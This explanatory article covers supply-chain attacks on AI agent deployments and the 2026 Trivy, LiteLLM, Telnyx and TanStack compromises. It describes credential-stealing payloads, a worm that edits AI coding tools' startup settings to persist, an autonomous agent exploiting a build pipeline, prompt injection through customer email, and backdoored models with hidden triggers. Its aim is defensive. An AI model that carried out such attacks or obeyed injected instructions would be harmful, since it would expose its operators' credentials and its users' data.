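# Supply-chain compromise of AI agents through model updates and third-party packages

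## What an agent deployment is made of and how its parts are updated

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions for a user or a company. The company that runs an agent usually writes only a small part of it. The rest comes from outside suppliers and includes open-source software, add-ons by authors the company has never met, and a model on an AI company's servers. These suppliers keep changing their parts after the agent is in use. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victim through a supplier's component or update, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's own systems first.

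An imaginary online retailer sells kitchen appliances and uses an agent to handle its support email. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the email, looks up the order in the customer database, issues a refund through the payment provider and sends a reply. Two engineers look after the system with help from a coding agent, which writes and runs software.

### The parts of the support agent

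The language model consists of weights, the learned numbers that turn an input text into an output text. The retailer never sees the weights because the model runs on the provider's servers. The model cannot open a database by itself, so a program called the agent framework runs tools for it. The framework passes the customer's email to the model, extracts the choice of tool from the model's output, runs the tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the case is closed.

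The retailer runs a model gateway between the framework and the model so that it can switch providers without rewriting its code. LiteLLM is a popular gateway, and its *Getting Started* describes a single interface to more than 100 models and a version that companies can host themselves. Real Python's *LiteLLM* explains that the gateway issues a separate virtual key to each team and tracks that team's spending. The gateway therefore holds the real keys for all the model providers, which made LiteLLM an attractive target when attackers published poisoned versions of it in March 2026.

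The framework and gateway are both packages, bundles of code published for reuse. They are also dependencies of the support agent, meaning outside software that it needs to run. Packages come from a registry, a public download site such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Other registries carry models (Hugging Face) or skills (ClawHub). A skill is an installable bundle of instructions, and often code, that extends an agent; the retailer uses one for warranty claims. A tool server, or MCP server, is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The retailer's parcel carrier runs one, which the support agent uses to track deliveries.

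The build pipeline (CI/CD) is an automated system that runs whenever an engineer changes something. It fetches the packages, tests and builds the software, and puts the new version into service. Credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, give the deployment access to the mailbox, the database, the payment provider, the models and the cloud account.

The retailer is invented, but these are ordinary routes for an update:

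| Part | Who publishes it | How an update arrives | Who at the retailer looks at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | An open-source project or an AI company | As a new version in a registry | An engineer reads the release notes, seldom the code |
| Model gateway | An open-source project | As a new version in a registry | An engineer reads the release notes, seldom the code |
| Other packages | Many separate maintainers | Mostly along with the packages that need them | Nobody; the automated tests run |
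| Hosted model | An AI company | The provider changes the model or the systems around it | Nobody, unless the engineers rerun their tests |
| Skills | Anyone with an account at the skill registry | Someone, or the agent, downloads a new copy | An engineer read the first version |
| Tool servers | The carrier, for parcel tracking | The carrier changes its own server, and the retailer installs nothing | Nobody |
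| Build pipeline | A hosting company and the authors of ready-made steps | A version label moves to new code | Nobody |
| Credentials | The services that issue them | Staff replace them, or they expire | The engineers, when they set them up |

Engineers assemble a build pipeline from ready-made steps and refer to each by a label such as "v4". The step's owner can move that label to different code, so PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends naming one exact revision instead. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that skill authors publish their work without the update bots and automatic checks of older registries. A skill can also bring in packages and online services. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the versions and origins of these dependencies are largely unstated, so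 an engineer who has read the skill's instructions has not seen everything it will run.

### How an installer chooses a version

When an engineer asks for a package without naming a version, pip, Python's standard installer, starts with the most recent one. It then reads that version's list of dependencies, takes the most recent version of each, and continues down the tree. *Dependency Resolution*, part of pip's manual, illustrates this with a made-up package called tea, which needs hot-water, spoon and cup. If the latest cup does not work with the chosen spoon, pip backtracks and tries older cups until it finds one that fits. Engineers can narrow the choice with ">=3.1", which admits version 3.1 and everything after it, or "==3.1", which admits only 3.1. According to Astral's *Resolver internals*, uv, another Python installer, also generally picks the latest version.

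A package that an engineer installs can bring in other packages, called transitive dependencies. These add up quickly. When Willison (2026) used pip to list two packages and everything they needed, the file was 519 lines long, with several lines per package. The retailer's engineers may have chosen a dozen packages, but they did not choose most of the code that runs in the agent.

An installer with no further instructions may therefore fetch a release that is minutes old. It may also run the release's code immediately, because pip by default does not check for remote tampering and executes code from the packages it installs, as pip's *Secure installs* warns. JavaScript tools have become stricter about running such code. npm 12 blocks installation scripts unless the user has allowed them, according to *package manager trends* (2026), a round-up of changes in such tools. Still, many installs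 take the newest release, including 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs, according to PyPI.

### Pins, lock files and cooldowns

Pinning fixes a component to one exact version or content hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. A version pin relies on the registry never replacing the file behind a version number. PyPI forbids such replacements, but a hash protects the retailer even if someone breaks into PyPI, according to Debian's copy of the pip manual. Once an engineer gives pip a hash for one package, pip by default requires hashes for all of them, including transitive dependencies, because one unchecked package is enough to let bad code in.

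A lock file records these choices for all dependencies, so the pipeline installs the same set every time. PyPI does not count a plain list of packages and version numbers as a lock file, because it lacks hashes.

A lock file fixes the version of each package, whether or not that version is safe. If engineers refresh the file while a poisoned version is the newest one, they lock in that version, but if they never refresh it, they keep every flaw that the maintainers have since repaired. Many companies leave the refreshing to an update bot such as GitHub's Dependabot, which checks the registries for new versions and opens a pull request, a proposed change that an engineer can accept or refuse. This allows some review, but the proposed change is typically a new version number in a list and doesn't include the package's code.

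Waiting before installing a new release reduces the risk of installing a malicious one. The exposure window, the time during which people can download a malicious release, tends to last hours for popular packages, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. A cooldown is a rule that a new release must have been public for a set time before anyone installs it. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced. Dependabot proposes security fixes without this delay.

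### Publishing tokens and attestations

Pins and cooldowns are precautions for the person downloading a package. The maintainer releases new versions using a credential called a publishing token. Anyone who steals the token can also release new versions, which look like routine updates to users. PyPI's traditional tokens are long-lived, so a thief can wait months before using one. PyPI now recommends Trusted Publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a particular build pipeline and gives it a token that soon expires, so a thief would have to use a stolen token quickly.

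Releases made in this way can carry a provenance attestation, a signed statement of where and how the maintainer's systems built the release. The signature binds the file's hash to an identity, such as a GitHub workflow in PyPI's example. If a package has always come from one source and a new version comes from another, or has no attestation, the user's tools can detect the change. But PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains that an attestation shows where a package came from and leaves users to decide whether to trust that source. If an attacker adds harmful code before the build, the pipeline will still sign it.

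### Versions of a hosted model

None of this applies neatly to a model on someone else's servers, because the retailer has no file to hash and can only choose a name. A snapshot name always refers to one version of the model, whereas the provider can point a model alias to a new version. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that it pointed to a different snapshot from 7 October 2026. "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias because it has no date, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that it refers to one fixed snapshot. The older "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias. An agent tool may also add its own aliases. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, "sonnet" means the latest Sonnet model.

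A snapshot name guarantees less than a hash does. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a snapshot name, but it does change surrounding systems, such as safety classifiers, and says this occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. Customers also cannot stay on one snapshot indefinitely, because providers retire old models. OpenAI gives customers notice so that they can test a replacement and switch to it.

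### Malicious, flawed or merely different

A malicious release is a version that someone published with harmful content. For example, a thief with a stolen publishing token might add a few lines to the package that the support agent uses to open PDF receipts. The new lines copy the retailer's keys as soon as the pipeline installs the package. The engineers then have to remove that version, usually by going back to an older one, and replace every key that the code could have read.

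An accidental flaw is an honest author's mistake. The same PDF package might mishandle one kind of damaged file. Installing it does no harm by itself; an attacker must still get such a file through the agent to the faulty code. Once the flaw is listed under a public identifier, called a CVE number, it counts as a known vulnerability, and the usual fix is to install a newer version. Li and colleagues note that the two problems need different detection methods. Malware detection looks for evidence of malicious behaviour, while flaw detection traces how data moves through legitimate code.

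The retailer needs to know whether it is dealing with a malicious release or an unfixed flaw, because the remedies are opposite. Going back to last month's version removes a malicious release but also restores the flaws that have been fixed since. A cooldown that keeps out a poisoned version would also delay a fix, which is why Dependabot exempts security fixes.

An update can change what an agent does even if it contains nothing malicious and no known flaw. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Although the fix was an improvement, a support agent that assesses photographs of broken kettles might have refused a refund the day before the fix and granted it the day after. Security scanners would not have flagged the change, so only the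 retailer's own tests could have revealed it.

With downloaded models, it is harder to tell a malicious release from one that is merely different. A model file may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a certain phrase. Such a file is a malicious release, but it can pass ordinary tests because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

### Why an agent is not ordinary software

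The support agent is useful because it can combine the mailbox, the customer database and the payment account, so it holds credentials for all three. Harmful code in any package that runs alongside it may be able to read all of these credentials. A payroll program also has a supply chain, but it needs credentials only for payroll.

The agent also reads content from strangers. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that content for the agent to follow, such as a line in a complaint email that tells it to forward other customers' addresses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes the problem to an inverted order of trust. The developer's instructions should rank first, followed by the operator's, the user's, and finally outside content, but most agents pass outside content to the model without marking it as less trustworthy.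 Prompt injection also makes accidental flaws in packages more dangerous. In ordinary software, a developer writes and reviews the calls to a package, whereas an agent composes them as it runs, partly from text that an attacker may have written.

Finally, an agent may install components itself. The retailer's coding agent can run the install command on its own during a task and add a package to the support agent. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) argues that this removes an accidental safeguard, since a developer who glances at the command before pressing enter may notice a misspelt name.

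Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes by coding agents and humans in public code projects. When agents added or updated a package, they picked a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for humans. That gap is small, and the two groups may have had different tasks. In total, the agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerabilities and fixed 826, while the humans' changes introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

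Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested newer models on 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a package. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs that counted, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Many of these outdated versions were in the ready-made steps of build pipelines, where both models wrote version labels from memory and the labels were out of date every time. Without those runs, the figures fall to about 10% and 22%. Neither model declared an outdated version in the Python and npm tasks, largely because the agents used install commands that look up the latest release. Sharma and colleagues propose blocking every outdated choice and directing the agent to the newest version. That would spare the retailer many old flaws, but without a cooldown it would also direct the coding agent to a release that nobody has had time to inspect.

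## How a poisoned package release steals credentials: the LiteLLM attack of March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines. A scanner needs to read almost everything around it, so a poisoned one is unusually dangerous. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP planted credential-stealing code in Trivy, collected keys from the pipelines that ran it, and used some of those keys to poison other projects, including LiteLLM.

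### The Trivy scanner, 19 March

TeamPCP got in because Aqua had not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. The security company SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces that break-in to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's build pipeline and took a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at the same time, so an intruder who still had some access may have read the new ones.

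Projects on GitHub can run Trivy through a ready-made pipeline step, which they select by version label. At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, TeamPCP used its remaining access to point 76 of that step's 77 labels, and all seven labels of a companion step, at malicious code. Four minutes later, Trivy's own release system published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes its distribution through container registries, Linux packages and the project's download site. A pipeline set to fetch one of the redirected labels or the newest Trivy now received the attackers' code, even if it had used the same label for months.

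The code in the pipeline steps searched for credentials in the memory of the program that runs pipeline jobs and in the places where they are usually stored. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that looked like Aqua's, with two letters swapped. If the transfer failed and the job held a usable GitHub token, the code created a public repository in the victim's own account and uploaded the stolen data there.

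Aqua revoked the compromised token about five hours after the attack began, but by then TeamPCP had other people's credentials. From 20 March the group spread a worm, a program that copies itself, through npm. On each infected machine the worm stole npm publishing tokens, looked up which packages they could publish, raised the version numbers slightly and republished the packages with itself inside. It kept the original descriptions so that the packages looked unchanged. Datadog Security Labs counted 28 poisoned packages from one publisher and 16 from another. On 22 March the attackers put two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, where they stayed for about ten hours. On 23 March they poisoned pipeline steps and editor extensions from Checkmarx, another security company.

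### How the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token

LiteLLM's build pipeline also ran Trivy. According to the threat-intelligence company CloudSEK (2026), the pipeline installed the scanner through the operating system's package manager without specifying a version, so it received the poisoned release as a routine update. During the scan, the malicious code could read the pipeline's credentials, including the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.

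LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer named three causes in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). First, the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, which let the malicious code in. Second, all the steps of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, so a tool that only had to scan the code could reach credentials meant for the publishing step. Third, those credentials were long-lived and stored in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Because the publishing token was long-lived, the attackers could still use it on 24 March, up to five days after stealing it.

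Within three days, the LiteLLM team had replaced its keys, pinned its GitHub pipeline steps and started to split the pipeline into four isolated parts, with short-lived credentials for publishing. LiteLLM resumed releases on 30 March with version 1.83.0, after a forensic audit by Google's security firm Mandiant (Hartman, 2026).

Published accounts disagree about how the malicious releases reached PyPI after the token was stolen. CloudSEK wrote that the poisoned build produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) points instead to an attacker who bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files to PyPI directly. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK replied that the accounts describe "different stages of the same attack chain". That explains the theft of the token and its later use, but CloudSEK's original claim still conflicts with LiteLLM's account,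 because a build publishing a release and an attacker uploading one directly are different events.

More evidence supports the direct upload. The official advisory on the two releases attributes the upload to a token exposed through Trivy, and neither release has a counterpart in LiteLLM's public code repository. The malicious lines existed only in the files on PyPI, so reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed them.

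### Two versions, thirteen minutes apart

The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both carried the same payload, the part of malicious code that does the damage, but had different triggers.

In version 1.82.7, the payload was in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway server. The payload ran only when a program loaded that file, so it did not affect developers who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models. Thirteen minutes later, the attackers removed this limitation by adding a startup file, litellm_init.pth.

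Installing a Python package normally just copies files into a folder, and the code in them runs when a program imports (loads) the package. Files ending in .pth are an exception. Python reads every .pth file in its package folder each time it starts, before it runs any program. These files usually list more folders for Python to search, but they can also contain lines of code, which Python executes. With 1.82.8 installed, any Python program in the same environment would therefore launch the payload. At the imaginary retailer, a nightly script that adds up refunds would have launched it, even though the script has nothing to do with language models.

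*LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by FutureSearch, which published the original disclosure, goes further and counts all 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as environments where the malware ran during installation. That is probably too strong, because pip is a Python program that has already started when it writes the new file. The file normally takes effect the next time Python starts, though in a build pipeline that may be only seconds later.

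Once running, the payload collected these things:

- environment variables, including those that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic API keys
- keys for logging in to other machines and for cloud accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft
- database passwords, build pipeline secrets and cryptocurrency wallets
- the history of commands typed on the machine, which can contain passwords

The payload encrypted the collected data with a new key, then encrypted that key with the attackers' public key, so that only the attackers could decrypt the data. It then sent everything to a domain that contained the name LiteLLM but did not belong to the project. A victim who had recorded the outgoing traffic could not tell from it what had been stolen.

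Uninstalling the package was not enough, because the payload took two further steps. It set up a background service that regularly checked a second server for more programs to run, and this service remained after the package was removed. The payload also searched for credentials to Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines. If it found usable ones, it could start containers with high privileges and spread from one program to the whole group of machines. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises victims to replace every credential the payload could have reached and rebuild critical systems from clean copies.

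### The crash that exposed the attack

On 24 March, production systems that used LiteLLM started failing, with runaway processes and processors at full load, according to Trend Micro. In the case that led to the disclosure, a coding agent's plugin had pulled in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency.

The attackers had made a programming mistake. Their startup file launched a second Python process to steal credentials. When that process started, it read the same startup file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory, a failure known as a fork bomb. Engineers who investigated the crashes traced them to the LiteLLM package. SOCRadar argues that the attack would have lasted considerably longer without this bug, which seems right, since victims would otherwise have had little to notice.

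Bot accounts flooded the discussion of the attack on LiteLLM's GitHub page to slow the warning down. An analysis by Rami McCarthy, cited by FutureSearch, found that 76% of them matched accounts that had earlier drowned out reports about Trivy. PyPI still received 13 reports from users through its button for reporting malware.

### How long the releases were available and how many people downloaded them

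Sources disagree on the length of the exposure window. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch puts it at 46 minutes, ending at 11:25 UTC, when, according to its timeline, PyPI quarantined the releases, which stopped further downloads. PyPI puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes, from upload to quarantine.

All three windows are supposed to measure the same thing, so they cannot all be right, and the longer one is better supported. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, PyPI's intervals put the first report at about 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. A quarantine at 11:25 would have come about half an hour before the first report. PyPI also carried out the quarantine itself and published the intervals between the steps, whereas LiteLLM and FutureSearch do not explain where their end times come from.

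The download counts also support a window of about two and a half hours. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the two versions in a public copy of PyPI's logs, but it searched only the 46 minutes up to 11:25. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole window. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute across all versions. If the 119,000 downloads had happened in 46 minutes, the rate would have been about 2,600 a minute, well above that total. Over two and a half hours, the rate is about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal total, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installs take the newest version. FutureSearch most likely counted only the first part of PyPI's total.

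Because of this difference, a company that searched its logs only up to 11:25 would have missed more than half of the period. LiteLLM avoids this problem in its advice by treating every installation or upgrade between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day as suspect. By 16:00, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions.

Neither download count measures the number of victims, because a build pipeline may download the same package on every run, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads. Of the 46,996 downloads in FutureSearch's count, 14,532 were of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only if a program loaded the gateway server. But a single download by a pipeline with access to production systems could expose a whole company.

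### Which users could receive the poisoned versions

Installing an agent framework or other tool that depends on LiteLLM often installed LiteLLM too; SOCRadar names DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency, then checked which LiteLLM versions each would have accepted at the time of the attack.

| What the package asked for | Packages | Could it bring in a poisoned version? |
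|---|---|---|
| Any version of LiteLLM | 283 (12%) | Yes |
| A minimum version, with no maximum | 1,388 (59%) | Yes |
| A range that included the poisoned versions | 383 (16%) | Yes |
| A range that ended before 1.82 | 74 (3%) | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 (9%) | No |

In total, the requirements of 2,054 packages, or 88%, allowed the poisoned versions. This should not be read as 88% of users, because the table counts an abandoned hobby project the same as a popular framework. The search covered only packages that name LiteLLM directly, so it missed those that get it through another package.

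Accepting a range of LiteLLM versions was not necessarily careless, because a library that requires one exact version will conflict with any library that requires a different one. Whoever builds the finished application then chooses the exact version. Anyone who installed from a lock file made before the attack got the old version, whatever range the library allowed. But a library developer's own lock file protects only that developer's builds. It isn't distributed with the library, so a new user who installs the library without a lock file gets the newest compatible version of LiteLLM.

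People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe for a similar reason. A Docker image is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM builds its official gateway image from a pinned list of dependencies and does not use the PyPI packages that the attackers replaced. Customers of its hosted service and people who installed from the source code on GitHub were also unaffected. But a company that built its own image during the window and let pip fetch the newest LiteLLM would have included the malicious version in it. That image would remain dangerous even after PyPI deleted the release, because starting it requires no new download.

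### Telnyx, 27 March

Three days later the attackers published two poisoned versions of Telnyx, a package for adding telephone services to software. PyPI also traces this attack to a token exposed through Trivy. The malicious code ran when a program imported the package. It downloaded what appeared to be an audio file, extracted a second program hidden in the sound data, and ran that program to steal credentials.

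The second program used the same public key as the LiteLLM payload to encrypt the data it stole. Only someone with the matching private key can read that data, so the shared key is much better evidence of a common attacker than a similar coding style would be.

The Telnyx releases were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than the LiteLLM releases, even though PyPI quarantined them automatically this time. The automatic system depends on reports from trusted researchers, which count for more than those from ordinary users. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 57 minutes later.

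### The stolen files that surfaced in August

In August 2026 CloudSEK reported much larger figures for the attack. It said it had obtained data about more than 2,500 companies and "434,000 CI/CD pipelines potentially exposed", and it published a searchable list of organisations. In InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), the security firm Hudson Rock then described what appears to be the same collection as a 153 GB archive containing 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked part of it to 2,488 company domains. SOCRadar worked with records for 2,188 organisations and attributes the difference to which records contain enough information to identify an owner.

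The three companies probably looked at the same files, or at lists drawn from them, so their similar totals do not independently confirm one another. All three also sell services that warn customers about this kind of exposure, which gives them a reason to prefer the larger-sounding description but does not make the files false.

The figure of 434,000 pipelines is wrong. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that 434,000 is the number of captured files and transfers of stolen data, and that one file corresponds roughly to one run of a job. A pipeline is a standing system that may run jobs many times a day. If the retailer's pipeline had run forty jobs during the campaign, it could have left forty files. The French telecoms company Orange alone has 5,642 runs in the published list. Hudson Rock attributed 118,829 files to 2,488 domains, an average of 48 each. Nobody has published a count of distinct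 pipelines, but it must be far below 434,000.

The count of organisations could be too high or too low. Hudson Rock could attribute only 27% of the files, and many of the rest contain working passwords and keys but no company name, so some victims are missing from every list. Files can also be attributed to the wrong organisation. One file contained a developer's email address at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the servers it named belonged to SiriusXM's subsidiary AdsWizz. An investigator who relied on the email address would have warned the wrong security team.

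CloudSEK labels each match "high" or "medium" confidence. A high rating means CloudSEK is fairly sure whose system a file came from. The organisation's own domain must appear, and CloudSEK looks mainly at the machine's identity and the developers' email domains. The rating does not measure how much the organisation lost or whether an attacker used the stolen keys. Volkswagen, for example, has a high-confidence entry with 2,242 runs and no exposed secrets. X Corp's entry lists 3,459 secrets and 1,153 runs, exactly three secrets per run, so the same three secrets may well have been counted repeatedly.

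If a file is genuine and CloudSEK has identified its owner correctly, data did leave that organisation's pipeline. But the file may contain nothing useful, or only a key that soon expired or was replaced in time. Only evidence from the organisation's own systems, such as a login with the stolen key, can confirm that attackers went on to compromise them. It still makes sense for a listed organisation to replace its keys without waiting for such evidence. In SOCRadar's records, 321 organisations had exposed Amazon cloud keys and 157 had exposed OpenAI keys.

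### Did most of the data come from LiteLLM?

The LiteLLM attack cannot account for all of this credential theft, although news reports generally attributed it to LiteLLM. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), for example, wrote that the attack had harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. But SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations (95%) showed collection activity before 24 March, when the poisoned LiteLLM releases did not yet exist.

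The finding depends on the timestamps, and SOCRadar does not explain exactly what they record or which clock produced them. But they closely fit the known events. The earliest is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy came out. The number of organisations rose again on 22 and 23 March, while the second batch of malicious Trivy images was on Docker Hub. A clock error would be unlikely to produce both matches. CloudSEK's notes on its method list Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM as sources of the data, although its headline figures appear under LiteLLM's name.

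At most, then, 103 organisations first appeared on 24 March, and some of those may have been late victims of Trivy. LiteLLM may still have harmed more than 103 organisations. One that lost data through Trivy on 20 March could have lost more through LiteLLM four days later, and SOCRadar's calculation would still place it in the earlier group. The archive may also contain less of what LiteLLM's users lost. It consists largely of files from build pipelines, but LiteLLM also runs on developers' laptops and production servers, and its payload sent data to a different address from the one used in the Trivy attack.

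The 95% figure is therefore good evidence of where this archive came from, but not of how much damage the LiteLLM releases did. An organisation on the list that never installed LiteLLM should not dismiss its entry as a mistake, and should check whether it ran Trivy or the Checkmarx tools from 19 March onwards.

### A confirmed case: the European Commission

A few victims have confirmed that attackers did more than collect keys. Checkmarx said that attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to gain access to its code repositories, and the AI recruiting company Mercor confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, gives the most detailed public account, which concerns the European Commission.

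The Commission had received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. On 19 March, the day of the Trivy attack, the attacker obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. The attacker used a scanning tool to search for more secrets, then attached a new access key to an existing user, which was less likely to attract attention than creating a new user. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March.

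The account was part of the hosting service behind the europa.eu websites. The attacker copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and the contents of some emails. The data relate to as many as 71 clients of the service, 42 of them inside the Commission and at least 29 in other EU bodies. On 28 March ShinyHunters, a data extortion group, published all the data on its leak site. The stolen key could also have given access to other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had used it to do so.

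CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the key was stolen through Trivy, because the dates match, the attacker went after Amazon credentials as the Trivy malware did, and the Commission was running a compromised version of Trivy at the time. The first two reasons would fit many other thefts, but the third makes the explanation convincing because it places the malicious code inside the Commission's systems on the right day.

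### The FBI warning and the arrests

Deleting a poisoned package from a registry does not disable the keys it has already stolen. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), an alert of 2 July, warned that criminals working with the group would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original attacks. It told organisations to replace all pipeline secrets, publishing tokens and cloud credentials that had been accessible during the exposure windows.

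SOCRadar found a seller on Telegram already offering more than 150 GB of data from the LiteLLM, Trivy and npm attacks as a single bundle. SOCRadar also reports that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one Vect ransomware attack in which the criminals used credentials from TeamPCP.

On 26 August Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The men face 14 charges in total. The charges against the younger man include unauthorised modification of data and dealing with at least $100,000 in proceeds of crime, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. Police estimate that the whole campaign led to the theft of more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 GB of data, as iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants"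 of TeamPCP hacking group* (2026) reports.

It is less clear whether the arrests reached the people who poisoned LiteLLM. At the police press conference, an FBI representative called the 21-year-old the group's alleged leader and linked the arrests to the attacks of March 2026 (transcript in ramimac.me, 2026). The 21-year-old had told KrebsOnSecurity in July that he stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP just before the LiteLLM attack and that at least one other person had since taken over. He also said he had earned about $20,000 in total from the group, a fifth of the minimum sum named in the charge. A suspect has obvious reasons to make these claims, and KrebsOnSecurity offers no independent evidence for them.

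## Attacks that get past signed releases and short-lived credentials

The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM used one stored publishing token, which still worked up to five days after they stole it. Trusted Publishing is meant to eliminate such stored tokens. npm made provenance attestations generally available in October 2023 and Trusted Publishing in July 2025, according to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*. In 2026, some attackers published malicious releases through Trusted Publishing, and others bypassed it.

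### How npm checks who is publishing

To set up Trusted Publishing on npm, a maintainer names the GitHub repository and the workflow file that may publish a package. A workflow file lists the jobs that a build pipeline runs and the events that start them. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token to the job. npm checks this token against the maintainer's entry and exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). npm also generates a provenance attestation for the release.

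Any code that runs inside the release job may be able to obtain the job's identity token. npm can check whether a request came from the right job, but not whether the maintainer intended it.

### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack, a group of open-source libraries for building web applications, had followed the usual security advice. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, it used Trusted Publishing, had no long-lived npm token, and required two-factor login from every maintainer. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), citing the project's own investigation, reports that attackers still published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes.

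The attack began with a proposed code change. Anyone can copy a public project on GitHub and propose changes from the copy, known as a fork. GitHub normally gives few privileges to the automatic checks on such proposals. It gives more to workflows triggered by the pull_request_target event, because these run as part of the original project. They suit chores such as labelling proposals, but one of TanStack's also ran code from the proposal, so a stranger's code could run inside TanStack's pipeline.

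The attackers used this access to alter the pipeline's cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse instead of downloading or building them again. When TanStack's release job next ran, it loaded the altered files from the same cache and ran the attackers' code.

Like the malware in Trivy, that code searched the memory of the program that runs pipeline jobs. It extracted the identity token that GitHub had issued for the release job. The token named the right repository and workflow, so npm accepted the malicious versions and they carried valid attestations. Rapid7 notes that the attackers did not modify the publishing workflow.

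The attackers stole an identity token, which is a credential, so CybelAngel's statement that they "did not steal any credentials" is true only of stored credentials. The token's short life would have stopped a thief who wanted to sell it or use it the following week, but the attackers' program could use it immediately.

### How the worm spread and changed coding tools

The malicious TanStack versions carried a worm named Mini Shai-Hulud after an earlier npm worm. It stole credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. By the next day, security companies had counted at least 169 affected packages and 373 malicious versions across npm and PyPI, according to Borecraft (2026). These totals were still changing and differed between trackers.

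Several of the packages are common parts of AI agents. The worm reached both the npm and PyPI versions of the software that Mistral, a French AI company, publishes for calling its models. It also reached Guardrails AI, a package that checks a model's inputs and outputs. If the retailer had added Guardrails AI to make its support agent safer, a routine update could have exposed the agent's credentials. Another 65 packages belonged to UiPath, which sells software for automating office work.

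The worm also changed the settings of AI coding tools. Some of these tools, including Claude Code, can run a command automatically when a developer starts a session, for example to load a project's environment. The worm added its own command, so it could start again whenever the developer opened the tool, even after the developer had removed the infected package. A settings file inside a project can also reach colleagues who download the project but never installed the package.

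A developer who found an infected package therefore had to check the coding tools' settings as well as replace credentials. *Postmortem*, traeai's repost of TanStack's report, lists credentials for Amazon and Google cloud accounts, Kubernetes, GitHub and npm among those to replace.

### Two employee devices at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employee devices at the company. It gained access to some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and stole a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had used these credentials or reached customer data or production systems.

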